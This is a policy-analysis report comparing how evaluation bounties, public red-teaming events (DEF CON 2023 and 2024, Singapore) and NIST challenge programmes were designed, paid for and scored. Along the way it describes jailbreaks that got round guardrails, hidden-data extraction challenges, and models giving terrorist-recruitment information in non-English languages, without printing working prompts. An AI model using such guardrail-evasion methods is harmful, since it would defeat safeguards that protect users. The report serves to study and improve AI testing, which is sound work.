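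METR paid for the hours a professional would need to solve the task, while AISI paid for the hours spent building it. Suppose a professional can do the server task in two hours, but building the mock hosting company and the scorer takes 60. The maker would earn $600 from METR or £6,000–12,000 from AISI. A data puzzle that takes 20 hours to solve and 15 to write would earn $6,000 from METR or £1,500–3,000 from AISI. METR's formula therefore attracts long tasks that are quick to write, and long tasks are the most likely to stay hard. AISI's formula is better suited to tests that need an elaborate simulated world.

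METR also reviewed designs before people built them. It promised on its *Specification* page to reply within a few days, whereas AISI gave itself up to five weeks after its deadline. METR's check on finished work was stricter than AISI's. Under the rules in METR's *Quality Assurance*, a skilled person other than the author usually had to attempt the task before METR would pay, with only the information the agent would have and in a similar setup. The tester logged the time taken and wrote a review. METR made exceptions for tasks that had already been tried out, such as old homework assignments, and for tasks too long to attempt in full. AISI accepted one successful run by a human or a model, and its standard did not require the human to be someone other than the author, who is badly placed to notice instructions that others can't understand.

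METR left the contributor of a task to recruit its tester, and let the two divide the bounty as they liked. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) describes contributing a task under this arrangement. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR also hired people to time themselves on its tasks, but none of them completed this one, so the tester's report became METR's main evidence of how long it takes. abstractapplic insists that both were honest, but was still uneasy about an arrangement that rewards exaggeration. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

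The inflated figures, if there were any, seem to have done little damage. METR used the tasks in a well-known paper on how quickly AI agents are learning to do longer work. When abstractapplic removed every task whose length METR had only estimated, the trend hardly changed. But METR's formula lets an exaggeration affect both the payment and the measurement. At AISI, by contrast, a developer who overstates the hours needed to build a test gets overpaid, but the test's results don't change. A sponsor that wants to know how long a task takes people should hire the timekeepers itself and pay them the same whatever they report.

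Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the METR paper, replied to abstractapplic that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, plus more on the bounty and on the systems for running these trials. A government that budgets only for the bounties will underestimate the cost of a good set of tests.

### Fifty dollars a scenario in South Korea

Early in 2026, South Korea's AI Safety Institute tried a much cheaper approach, joining the company AIM Intelligence in asking the public for scenarios to use in a red-teaming competition. AIM Intelligence's *The Judgement Day* offered $50 for each scenario selected, with a limit of five per person. The deadline was 10 February. The organisers planned to announce their selection a week later and promised to pay by 22 February.

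A scenario describes a situation in which an AI agent might do something harmful or fail to do something necessary, such as approving a suspicious request or ignoring an emergency. It can include images, sound and documents. The agent must choose one action from a list, ideally of three to five, so a computer can score the answer without human or AI judges. The organisers asked for neutral action names such as "approve_request", because a name like "commit_fraud" would reveal the answer. They selected scenarios for realism and novelty.

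The price is low because contributors have little to do. They write the situation and the list of actions, and the organisers supply everything else, including the models and the people who will attack them. Even so, someone who values an hour at $100 and expects one scenario in five to succeed can justify spending only six minutes on each for the money. Most serious contributors must have wanted something else, such as the promised credit by name in the benchmark and any publications.

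A government also learns less from scenarios like these, where the agent picks from a list of actions. An agent choosing at random from three actions will be right a third of the time, whereas an agent acting at random will almost never set up a working server. Choosing "escalate" from a list also doesn't show that an agent would notice the emergency while doing other work.

Under the call's short, clear terms on rights, contributors could reuse their ideas elsewhere and gave AIM Intelligence a non-exclusive right to use, modify and publish the scenarios. The call gave the Korean institute no separate right, so it would need an agreement with the company to adapt the scenarios later. The organisers also planned to publish the scenarios as an open benchmark. That suits a project meant to help researchers everywhere, but future models may well be trained on them.

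## Running a public red-teaming event at DEF CON

A public body can ask almost anyone to help red-team a chatbot, because trying to make one misbehave doesn't take the days of work or the coding skill needed to write a usable test. In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked language models from eight companies over two and a half days at DEF CON in Las Vegas, in what was then the largest public red-teaming event.

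AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event. AI Village is a community of hackers and data scientists with its own space at DEF CON. SeedAI is a non-profit that works to widen access to AI. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that develops ways of testing AI systems, led the design of the challenges and has since run similar events with governments, including an online exercise for NIST.

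### Getting the companies to take part

The White House mainly contributed its influence. On 4 May, its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) named seven companies that had agreed to a public evaluation of their systems: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta had joined by August. The organisers listed Microsoft as a participant, but not as the maker of any of the eight models.

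According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, the companies agreed to take part only after the White House got involved, and even then they set conditions. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," said Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village.

The government also helped in smaller ways. Alan Mislove, an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote that his office had given the organisers technical advice on the design. The National Science Foundation supported the event too.

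### Fifty minutes at a laptop

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 Chromebooks to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). To seat more than 2,200 people once, the organisers had to fill each laptop about 14 times. About 2,500 people queued on the first day.

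All eight models ran on one platform built by Scale AI. The platform hid the models' names so that participants could not target a company they disliked or go easy on one they admired. It listed the challenges in random order, and participants chose which to attempt.

The organisers based the challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from 2022 that sets out five principles for automated systems. One challenge, under privacy, was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Others were to make it get a sum wrong, invent a landmark, or state that some group of people is less valuable than others.

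The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, label each of the 21 challenges with one or more principles that it tests. Fourteen come under safety and effectiveness, 11 under algorithmic discrimination, four under privacy and four under notice. None tests the fifth principle, that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and reach a human, which would be very hard to test in a conversation with a chatbot.

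Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. Five challenges about false information accepted only falsehoods that a grader could check on Wikipedia, which reduced disputes. Other challenges had no such reference. When one participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, the graders disagreed about whether the model had failed. Some thought it had only described the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, thought it had ranked people, since "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly". Disagreements like this come up in any contest that relies on human judgement.

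A panel of independent judges awarded points for accepted submissions, and the three highest scorers each won an NVIDIA graphics card worth about $4,500. NVIDIA, whose own model was among those attacked, donated the cards. Probably very few people took part for the prizes, since there were only three for 2,244 people.

### What the numbers count

Participants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. They submitted 6,384 of those conversations, and the graders accepted 2,702.

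That is an acceptance rate of 42.3%, but the organisers' slides give 45.39%. The slides' figure would be correct for 5,953 submissions, so the organisers may have left out 431 ungraded ones, though the slides don't explain the difference. The same slide gives an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but its totals imply 7.8. An agency that wants to use such figures should ask for the underlying data and redo the calculations.

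Neither percentage is an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Participants submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so both percentages leave out the 11,085 they never submitted. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) divided the accepted submissions by all conversations and got 15.5%. That is closer to a success rate, but the average conversation had more than nine messages and could contain several attempts.

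The results for single challenges need the same care. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) reports that graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths and 20% of those in which a model supposedly excused human rights violations, and concludes that contestants struggled with the second task. They may have, but every submission came from somebody who believed they had succeeded, so a low rate also means that graders and participants disagreed about what counted as success. The second task left more room for disagreement, because whether a paragraph excuses forced labour is a matter of interpretation, while a wrong sum is easy to recognise.

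Skill made a difference too. The graders accepted 58 of the 72 submissions from the three winners, or 81%, nearly twice the overall rate. Participants chose their own challenges, so the organisers learned most about the ones people found most fun. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while the one about overcorrecting for bias against minorities drew 191.

### Why nobody could compare the models

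In their April 2024 report on the event, the organisers acknowledged that the dataset does not show which company's model produced each answer and that the eight systems were not equivalent (passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024). Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra filters around it. CyberScoop reported that NVIDIA's model had more protection than others and that at least one had few or no safeguards.

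Either problem would have been manageable alone. An analyst could have studied the filtered products separately from the research models if the answers had carried labels, and a pooled result would have described all the systems reasonably well if they had been alike.

Together, these two problems leave the pooled result without a clear meaning. Suppose there are only two models, each with 100 submissions. If graders accept 80 against an unprotected research model and five against a well-guarded product, the combined rate is 42.5%. Two mediocre products with rates of 42% and 43% would give the same figure. A government would want to respond very differently to these two situations, but it couldn't use the combined rate to tell them apart. The combined rate would also rise if more participants happened to be given the unprotected model, even if neither model had got worse.

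Hiding the names from participants was sensible because it prevented bias, but the organisers could have kept the labels and published them afterwards. However, CyberScoop reported within days of the event that the final report would probably not be allowed to compare the companies' models, and the companies could have stayed away if the organisers had insisted. A government that organises a similar event could ask for a compromise, such as a confidential version of the data that includes the labels, but it has to ask before the companies sign.

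### What the government received, and when

Officials formed impressions of the event before the analysis of its results was finished. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, spent an hour trying the challenges and talking to students. Later that month Mislove published "immediate takeaways", including that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to identify new risks. He also wrote that analysis of the results was continuing, and that the organisers would give the data first to the companies so they could improve their models.

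The organisers had announced that approved researchers would get the data in September, that a first paper written with NIST and the Wilson Center, a think tank, would follow in October, and that the main report would come out in February 2024. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that OSTP and the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members interested in AI, would also share in the results.

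The main report appeared on 3 April 2024, almost eight months after the event. By then Anthropic, for one, had released a new generation of models. The report found that the chatbots were fairly hard to push into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into factual errors. These general findings had stayed more relevant than any single flaw would have. Employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models were tested, helped write the report, and the organisers let the partner companies and the government review it before publication. The organisers maintain that the analysis was independent.

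The US government spent very little money and got a dataset of 17,469 conversations and a report of general trends, but no result that it could raise with any individual company.

### A stricter event in 2024

AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* described the first event, in 2023, as a hunt for single examples of bad behaviour, which developers could dismiss as statistically irrelevant. Language models are partly random, and even a good one will occasionally misbehave. In August 2024, AI Village therefore asked participants to show that a model failed often enough to matter.

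The target was now a single model, a version of OLMo, which is an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened its conversations for harmful content. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people prepared 200 written reports over two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool. Several of the judges co-wrote the paper, so it is the organisers' own account, but a candid one.

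Participants worked from OLMo's model card, a document describing the model's purpose and performance. A "flaw" meant behaviour that contradicted the card or fell outside the model's stated purpose. This gave the judges a firmer basis for their rulings than their own opinions, and the organisers deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could meet. The approach also had a wider purpose. Avijit Ghosh, one of the organisers, complained to Goldman (2024), in *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*, that there was no proper channel for reporting problems such as bias, as there was for security bugs.

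To file a report, a participant collected prompts and answers through a web page or with Inspect, for which AISI had supplied example code. They then wrote an argument that the evidence contradicted the card and sent it to a panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation. The panel acted as the company receiving the complaint. It used AI Village's *Rubric* to check whether the report described a real violation, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the dataset was sound. Volunteers took the participants' side in disputes, and the plan also provided for independent experts.

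The organisers wanted more than one example because the card's claim allowed for some bad answers. The claim was that the model refused at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A model that refuses exactly 95% will answer at least one of 20 such questions 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so one bad answer is no evidence against the card. It will answer four or more only 1.6% of the time, so four bad answers would be strong evidence.

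That reasoning fails if the participant picks questions after seeing the answers. Someone who tries 80 questions should expect about four bad answers from the same model, and could submit those four with 16 harmless ones. The organisers guarded against this by logging every prompt and answer. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

### Changing the rules overnight

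The original rules were abandoned by the end of the first day. Most early reports showed one prompt that had worked once, and the panel kept sending them back, which frustrated participants.

After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for any report that justified changing the model card. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that they also added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt so that beginners could earn something. They went back over all the reports and paid more than 20 bounties. Most were for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's guardrails, and people could mass-produce these and earn $50 for each. By the end of the day the organisers had ruled that a jailbreak could earn only the $500 bounty, and only if it exposed a general weakness.

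McGregor and colleagues describe how one security engineer responded to these changes. The refusals annoyed him, the $50 payments kept him participating, and the ban on easy jailbreaks annoyed him again. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate general failures. His winnings of $2,350, which included $1,000 for the best body of work, were almost a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues doubt he would have persisted without the small payments, but they recommend limiting them.

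Such changes would be harder for a US agency running a cash contest under the civilian prize statute, because it has to announce its prizes and criteria in advance. If the agency expects to learn during the contest, it could announce both tiers at the start, cap the number of small payments per person, and reserve the right to amend the rules, as DARPA did.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single submission, showed that OLMo would give legal advice and make up laws. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls that the judges liked his first version, which had eight prompts, but wanted 20, so he added 12 more. The developers then amended the model card to say that the model could not replace a qualified professional.

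The correction was useful, though the event had created part of the problem. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document that participants never saw. While reading reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. The system responded to a harmful request by prompting OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the request. Some of the jailbreaks may therefore have exposed a weakness in the event's set-up. A sponsor can avoid this by running known attacks before the event to check that the system behaves as the developer says it should.

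The organisers planned the event in three months and ran it on four pieces of software that they had joined together. They spent much of the event effectively staffing a help desk. McGregor and colleagues most wished they'd had a tool that let participants label each answer as safe or unsafe. Without one, participants had to describe their labels in free text. The judges also had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean, and they required English on the second day.

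### Singapore's multilingual challenge

Three months later, the Singapore government held an event focused on languages other than English. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked with Humane Intelligence to test whether four models repeated cultural stereotypes in English and eight Asian languages. Partner institutes in nine countries helped find 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, who met in Singapore in November 2024. They flagged 2,209 answers, and trained graders accepted 1,335 (60%), according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In December, 308 people in seven countries took part online and flagged 3,104 answers, of which graders accepted 1,887 (61%).

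IMDA prepared more thoroughly than the DEF CON organisers. The experts met online beforehand to agree which biases mattered most in their countries, such as caste in India and regional origin in Vietnam. Participants in each country then tested three of the models under code names. IMDA told them to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking, because it wanted to know what people would encounter in everyday use. Graders got half a day of training and a written guide.

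The scoring system shaped the results. IMDA wanted short examples that it could turn into automatic tests, so it awarded three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three. It then found that 86.1% of the accepted answers had taken a single prompt. The models may well have been that easy to trip up, but the scoring also gave participants a reason to abandon longer attempts.

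Graders accepted 67.2% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA suggests that guardrails may work less well outside English. But IMDA's own staff and associates graded the English answers, while each country had its own grader for its language. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), that grader was the sixth member of the national delegation, and there were prizes for the best national teams. Even an honest grader might favour teammates. IMDA calls its findings "indicative signals" and lists other things that could distort them, but not this one. It could have checked for this bias by having someone outside the delegation grade a sample of the same answers.

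Participants also complained that the platform was buggy. Even so, IMDA published its report in February 2025, about three months after the gathering.

When Singapore repeated the exercise in January 2026, with more than 80 experts from 14 countries, it switched from bias to leaks of confidential data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes the new format, in which each application held a hidden string of text that was different for every participant. Participants scored by extracting the string and submitting it. A computer can check the string instantly, so nobody has to debate whether the attack worked. IMDA also calculated success rates from all attempts, which isn't possible with the 2023 figures from DEF CON. However, the new format tests a narrower question, since a hidden string can't be used to check whether a model has insulted someone.

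### Publicity, education or measurement

Some critics have called red-teaming security theatre, meaning that it reassures the public without making anyone much safer. The 2023 event was easy to criticise in this way. The White House announced it three months in advance and declared it a success before anyone had finished analysing the results. The companies got credit for openness even though the published data did not show which of them had done badly.

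A milder criticism, which the organisers largely accept, is that these events are more useful for teaching people than for measuring models. On its website for the 2024 event, AI Village said its main objective was to teach people how professionals evaluate models. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), written after that event, welcomed the greater rigour but still listed "What does red-teaming actually measure?" among the open questions.

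The organisers' main reply is that a company's own testers miss things. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), who include Chowdhury and an IMDA official, concede in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that red-teaming is "not a silver bullet", but argue that in-house teams are often too alike and tend to look for the harms their employer has already defined. Developers partly agree. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't do red-teaming on the event's scale internally and needs people from different backgrounds.

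Carlos Moreno, a participant in 2023 who runs a cultural non-profit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a leading figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist laws. A professional tester in San Francisco would be unlikely to ask that question or notice what was wrong with the answer.

The argument for involving a wider public is strongest for an event like Singapore's, which chose people for what they knew about their own societies. It is weaker for DEF CON, where most attendees are hackers. The organisers brought in 220 students in 2023, about a tenth of the participants, to broaden the mix. In 2024, McGregor and colleagues thought they had managed to judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar experience. A sponsor could test how much a wider public adds by giving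 the same models to a small professional team and seeing which failures only the volunteers found.

Public events may also be worth holding for the benefit of the people who attend. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes them as a way to make people more aware of how generative AI can fail and to bring communities' concerns into the discussion. A government can reasonably pay for an event with these aims, but it should then judge the event by what participants learned and not present the number of chatbots they broke as a measure of safety.

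The critics are right that the 2023 event was weak as measurement. The 2024 event was better, because a report with 20 prompts and a stated claim to refute can be proved wrong. Neither gave developers much they could use directly in their own testing. AI Village acknowledges in *Generative Red Team 3* that both produced findings in formats "difficult for vendors to use at-scale". For its third event, it asked participants to attack the evaluations and look for cases where a test misrepresents a model. A government that had just bought a server test from a stranger could use that kind of help, since hackers at such an event would probably find out fairly quickly whether the test's scorer could be fooled.

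## Testing submitted systems in NIST's challenge programmes

In its challenge programmes, NIST tests systems that outside teams submit, whereas at DEF CON the public attacked models that the organisers supplied. NIST publishes a plan that sets out the task, the data format and the scoring. Teams register, sign data agreements and send in their systems or their systems' output. NIST scores everyone on the same data, posts the results, and usually holds a closing workshop where the teams explain their methods.

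NIST (2024) says in its answers to questions about ARIA that it tests a technology only if the owner has submitted it. A government therefore can't use NIST's challenge programmes to learn about a particular company's model unless that company chooses to enter.

### What entrants get instead of money

None of the published rules for GenAI, ARIA or AITE mentions a prize. Entrants get a score on data they could not have obtained themselves, and a comparison with other teams. NIST can pay prizes, and it offered cash under the civilian prize statute in ARIAC, a robotics contest separate from ARIA. NIST's *ARIAC Cash Prize Eligibility* repeats the statute's nationality rule, which doesn't apply to contests without cash prizes. GenAI is open to foreign organisations, though some may need clearance from NIST's international office, according to the programme's FAQ (NIST, 2024). Individuals can enter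 only on behalf of an organisation.

Entrants can't make much commercial use of a good result. Under NIST's GenAI rules, they may publish their own scores but may not use their ranking in advertisements. They must also make at least one valid submission and send someone to the workshop.

### GenAI: writers against detectors

GenAI began in April 2024 with a pilot that set two kinds of system against each other. Generators wrote summaries of up to 250 words from a set of articles. Detectors scored each summary between 0 and 1, where a high score meant a machine had probably written it. In the first round, the detectors had to tell human summaries from ones that NIST had produced with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the next two rounds, NIST added summaries from the competing generator teams. Entrants thus kept supplying new and possibly harder test material, which NIST would otherwise have had to write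 or buy.

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some generators fooled most detectors, while some detectors caught almost every generator. Newer models were not always harder to catch. All 12 detector submissions listed in the paper's tables as doing well against GPT-3.5 did even better against GPT-4.

NIST scored detectors on two main measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The second, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the right answer, which is 1 for a machine summary and 0 for a human one. Lower scores are better, and NIST calculated the Brier score separately for human and machine summaries.

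A detector can have a very high AUC and still be dangerous to use. Suppose it gives every machine summary 0.9 and every human summary 0.6. It ranks them perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but a teacher who treated anything above 0.5 as machine-written would accuse every student. The problem shows up in the detector's Brier score on human text, which is 0.36 (0.6²). Iyer and colleagues consider anything above 0.25 poorly calibrated, and several of the submitted detectors were in that range. An agency that bought a detector based on AUC alone could end up flagging human writing as machine-written.

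Iyer and colleagues also conclude that detectors generally improved from round to round, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because both the test and the group of teams changed. Eleven detector teams entered the first round, eight the second and six the third. If the weaker teams were the ones that left, the average would have risen without any team improving. In the third round, the six teams made 160 submissions, about 27 each, and NIST's leaderboard updated automatically after each one. This let teams tune their systems to that particular test. NIST could have limited this by allowing fewer attempts, or by scoring each team's final system once on fresh data.

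The number of generator teams fell from six to three. Each submission in the first generator round contained only ten summaries, one per topic, so small differences between generators may mean little. As a sensible precaution, NIST excluded from its comparisons any case where the same team had built both the generator and the detector.

The final submissions came in on 27 January 2025, and NIST published its report that June. The wait was shorter than the almost eight months after DEF CON in 2023, probably because software did the scoring.

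### Finding faults in the test itself

In a second GenAI pilot, AI systems wrote unit tests for simple Python programs. NIST then ran the tests on correct and faulty programs to see whether they caught the errors. AISI faced a similar problem with its bounty, where somebody had to check that a scorer would accept good work and reject bad work.

The first round ran from July to September 2025. Before the second round opened that December, NIST rewrote some of the problem specifications because they did not make clear how a program should handle unusual inputs, according to NIST's *GenAI* page for the challenge. Because the correct output was undefined, an entrant's test could have failed a reasonable program or passed a wrong one. NIST had planned two rounds, so it could correct the specifications without abandoning the pilot. With a single contest and a large cash prize, it would have faced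 a harder choice between paying on a flawed test and changing the rules after teams had done the work.

As of October 2026, NIST listed new challenges on text and on image watermarks as ongoing, but had not yet posted the evaluation plan for the watermark challenge. It planned further challenges on images and audio.

### ARIA: one application, three kinds of test

In GenAI, NIST can score everything automatically because it knows who wrote each summary. ARIA examines what happens when people use an AI application, which is a harder question. NIST announced ARIA in spring 2024 and ran a pilot that autumn. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

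The applications were chatbots built for one or more of three scenarios. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe each scenario as a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk:

- **TV Spoilers:** the application discusses a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private data, trade secrets or dangerous information.
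- **Meal Planner:** it adapts recipes to the user's diet and allergies. The risk under study is that a system works worse for some groups of people than for others.
- **Pathfinder:** it gives travel advice. The risk is that it states falsehoods with confidence.

These stand-ins let NIST recruit members of the public and share its data without spreading anything hazardous. But a model's score on them may not predict how it handles dangerous information, and a good score doesn't show that the model is safe. Developers put much more effort into stopping a model from helping with weapons than into stopping it from revealing TV spoilers, so a model that reveals spoilers may still refuse to give away dangerous secrets.

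For each scenario, NIST wrote a "test packet" that defined what the application should and should not reveal. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation. Otherwise, an application could have earned a perfect score on the TV Spoilers scenario by refusing to discuss television.

Every application had to go through three levels of testing. Model testing used fixed scripts to check that the application could do its job. The eight prompts in the Meal Planner script began with a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then added complications such as a nut allergy and a guest with coeliac disease. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the application as they normally would, then filled in a questionnaire about whether they trusted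 its answers and would act on them. If red-teaming shows that an application can be made to invent a landmark, field testing can show whether an ordinary tourist would notice.

The *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) required software to produce all of a submitted application's responses, so that the entrant's staff could not type better ones. The application also had to return to the same starting state after each session, which kept one tester's conversation from affecting the next tester's.

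### Who tested, and who judged

Humane Intelligence ran the public red-teaming online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models across the three scenarios, trying to produce as many violations as possible (Kennedy et al.).

NIST asked the red-teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. This was an improvement on DEF CON's 2023 event, whose organisers had no count of attempts, although testers may misremember or differ in what they count as one attack.

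According to the pilot report (NIST, 2025), seven annotators then labelled 508 conversations from all three levels, making 1,582 annotations. Each enrolled tester was meant to try at least one application in every scenario. If all 457 red-teamers had done so, red-teaming alone would have produced at least 1,371 conversations. Either many people enrolled and did little, or NIST left much of their work unlabelled.

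The annotators often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken a rule. They found a violation in 185 cases and none in 445, and could not tell in another 111. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers. NIST also published a smaller, calibrated set of 267 decisions, in which 49 (18%) were violations. The two percentages are supposed to measure the same thing, so the gap shows how much a failure rate can depend on the way a sponsor handles disagreement between judges. Neither is an attack success rate, because both mix deliberate attacks with scripted tests and ordinary use.

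### How a measurement tree works

NIST combined these labels with the questionnaire answers using a "measurement tree". The raw data are the leaves. Each node summarises the leaves or nodes directly below it, and the top node gives a single score. If that score is bad, a reader can follow the branches down to see why.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers who work at or with NIST, illustrates the idea with four values: 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the first two form one group and the last two another, each group averages 2, and the overall score is 2. If every node takes the maximum instead, the groups score 3 and 2, and the overall score is 3. The grouping also matters. If the 1 is by itself and the other three values are together, averaging gives 1 and 2.33, for an overall score of 1.67. The data are the same in every case, so whoever designs the tree is deciding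 what counts as a bad result.

NIST published trees for three of the applications. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task.

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
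| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each column, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. This cautious rule is defensible because good results in a script should not cancel out failures with real users. But the Meal Planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the eight-prompt script, and its scores from the people who attacked it and the people who used it were much better (lower). An average of the three levels would have been 4.16. An official who saw only the 6.30 might reject an application that ordinary users had found fairly reliable, but might miss a problem with allergies if they saw only the average.

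NIST also decided after the testing which questions would count towards the score. Seeing the results first can sway even careful researchers, and NIST says it intends to make these choices at the design stage in future.

Under the strict ranking that Greenberg and colleagues define for trees of the same shape, one tree ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every node. If one meal planner resists attacks better and another serves ordinary users better, neither ranks higher. This avoids false precision, but a buyer choosing between them still has to decide which level matters more. Greenberg and colleagues add that the trees don't yet show how uncertain each score is, so they are better for describing systems than for comparing them. For a procurement official, that rules out the most obvious use, which is choosing between systems. According to the ARIA plan, the programme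 is not for oversight or certification.

The pilot report appeared on 13 November 2025, a year after the testing, which is a long delay given how quickly chatbots change. NIST had expected a full version of ARIA to involve hundreds of red-teamers and thousands of field testers. NIST's *Search Publications by* page lists a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations, published on 18 September 2026. The manual could let other organisations run such evaluations.

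### The CAMLIS exercise and its missing report

Humane Intelligence picked participants for a second event from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot and brought them to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security held in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October 2024. The pilot was thus a cheap way to screen red-teamers, though it favoured people who could produce many violations over those who looked for a few serious ones.

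Four companies had applied to have their systems attacked. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's software for making video avatars, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. It reports that about 40 researchers took part, more than the pool of 30 would allow, so some may have joined another way. Company representatives also attended.

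Over two days, participants working in two teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. This fits what Singapore's organisers suspected a few weeks later, that guardrails may work less well outside English. Testers got other systems to reveal personal data or give advice on cyberattacks. The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report, because the number of attempts isn't given and nobody outside can check how different the methods were from each other.

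The participants also tested NIST's own list of risks. NIST's profile of generative AI, AI 600-1, lists 12 risks, and the exercise used six categories. The Decoder reports that some were too vaguely defined to be useful. If two testers can't agree whether an answer falls under a category, counts for that category mean little. ARIA's scenarios drew on the same list. Finding the vague definitions may have been the most valuable result for the government, since a company can find flaws in its own model but has little reason to improve NIST's definitions.

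The report never came out. One participant confirms this in *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College website, noting that the date was January 2025 and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions". According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED investigation, several people familiar with the matter said the findings were held back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government may not be the whole explanation.

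NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, according to The Decoder, so there is no official explanation to compare with these accounts. Most of the accounts come from unnamed people, and none is based on a published document. The timing makes political caution a plausible motive, but doesn't show who made the decision. Kennedy and colleagues, whose paper describes the exercise, thank NIST in their acknowledgements but refer to the event's sponsor only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

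Volunteers did much of this work, and a reputation for finding flaws is one of the few rewards an unpaid tester can expect. An agency could protect that reward by agreeing at the start to publish the report by a set date, and to let the organiser release it, without hazardous details, if the agency misses that date.

### The hackathon in the AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, six months after the report should have appeared, the Trump administration called for a similar exercise. It asked several agencies, including the Pentagon, the Energy Department and CAISI, to coordinate a hackathon at which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. The plan set no date or budget, and no agency appears to have announced a hackathon under that recommendation by early December 2026.

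The same plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. A sponsor that builds its test categories on an official list should therefore keep a dated copy of the definitions it used, or it won't be able to compare one year's findings with the next.

### AITE: keeping the data sealed

In NIST's GenAI pilot, teams downloaded the test data, ran their own systems on it and sent back the output. NIST forbade them to examine the data by hand or train on it, but largely had to trust them to comply. NIST launched its newest programme, AITE, on 27 July 2026. AITE keeps the test data in a closed environment and tests the models there, so developers cannot train on it.

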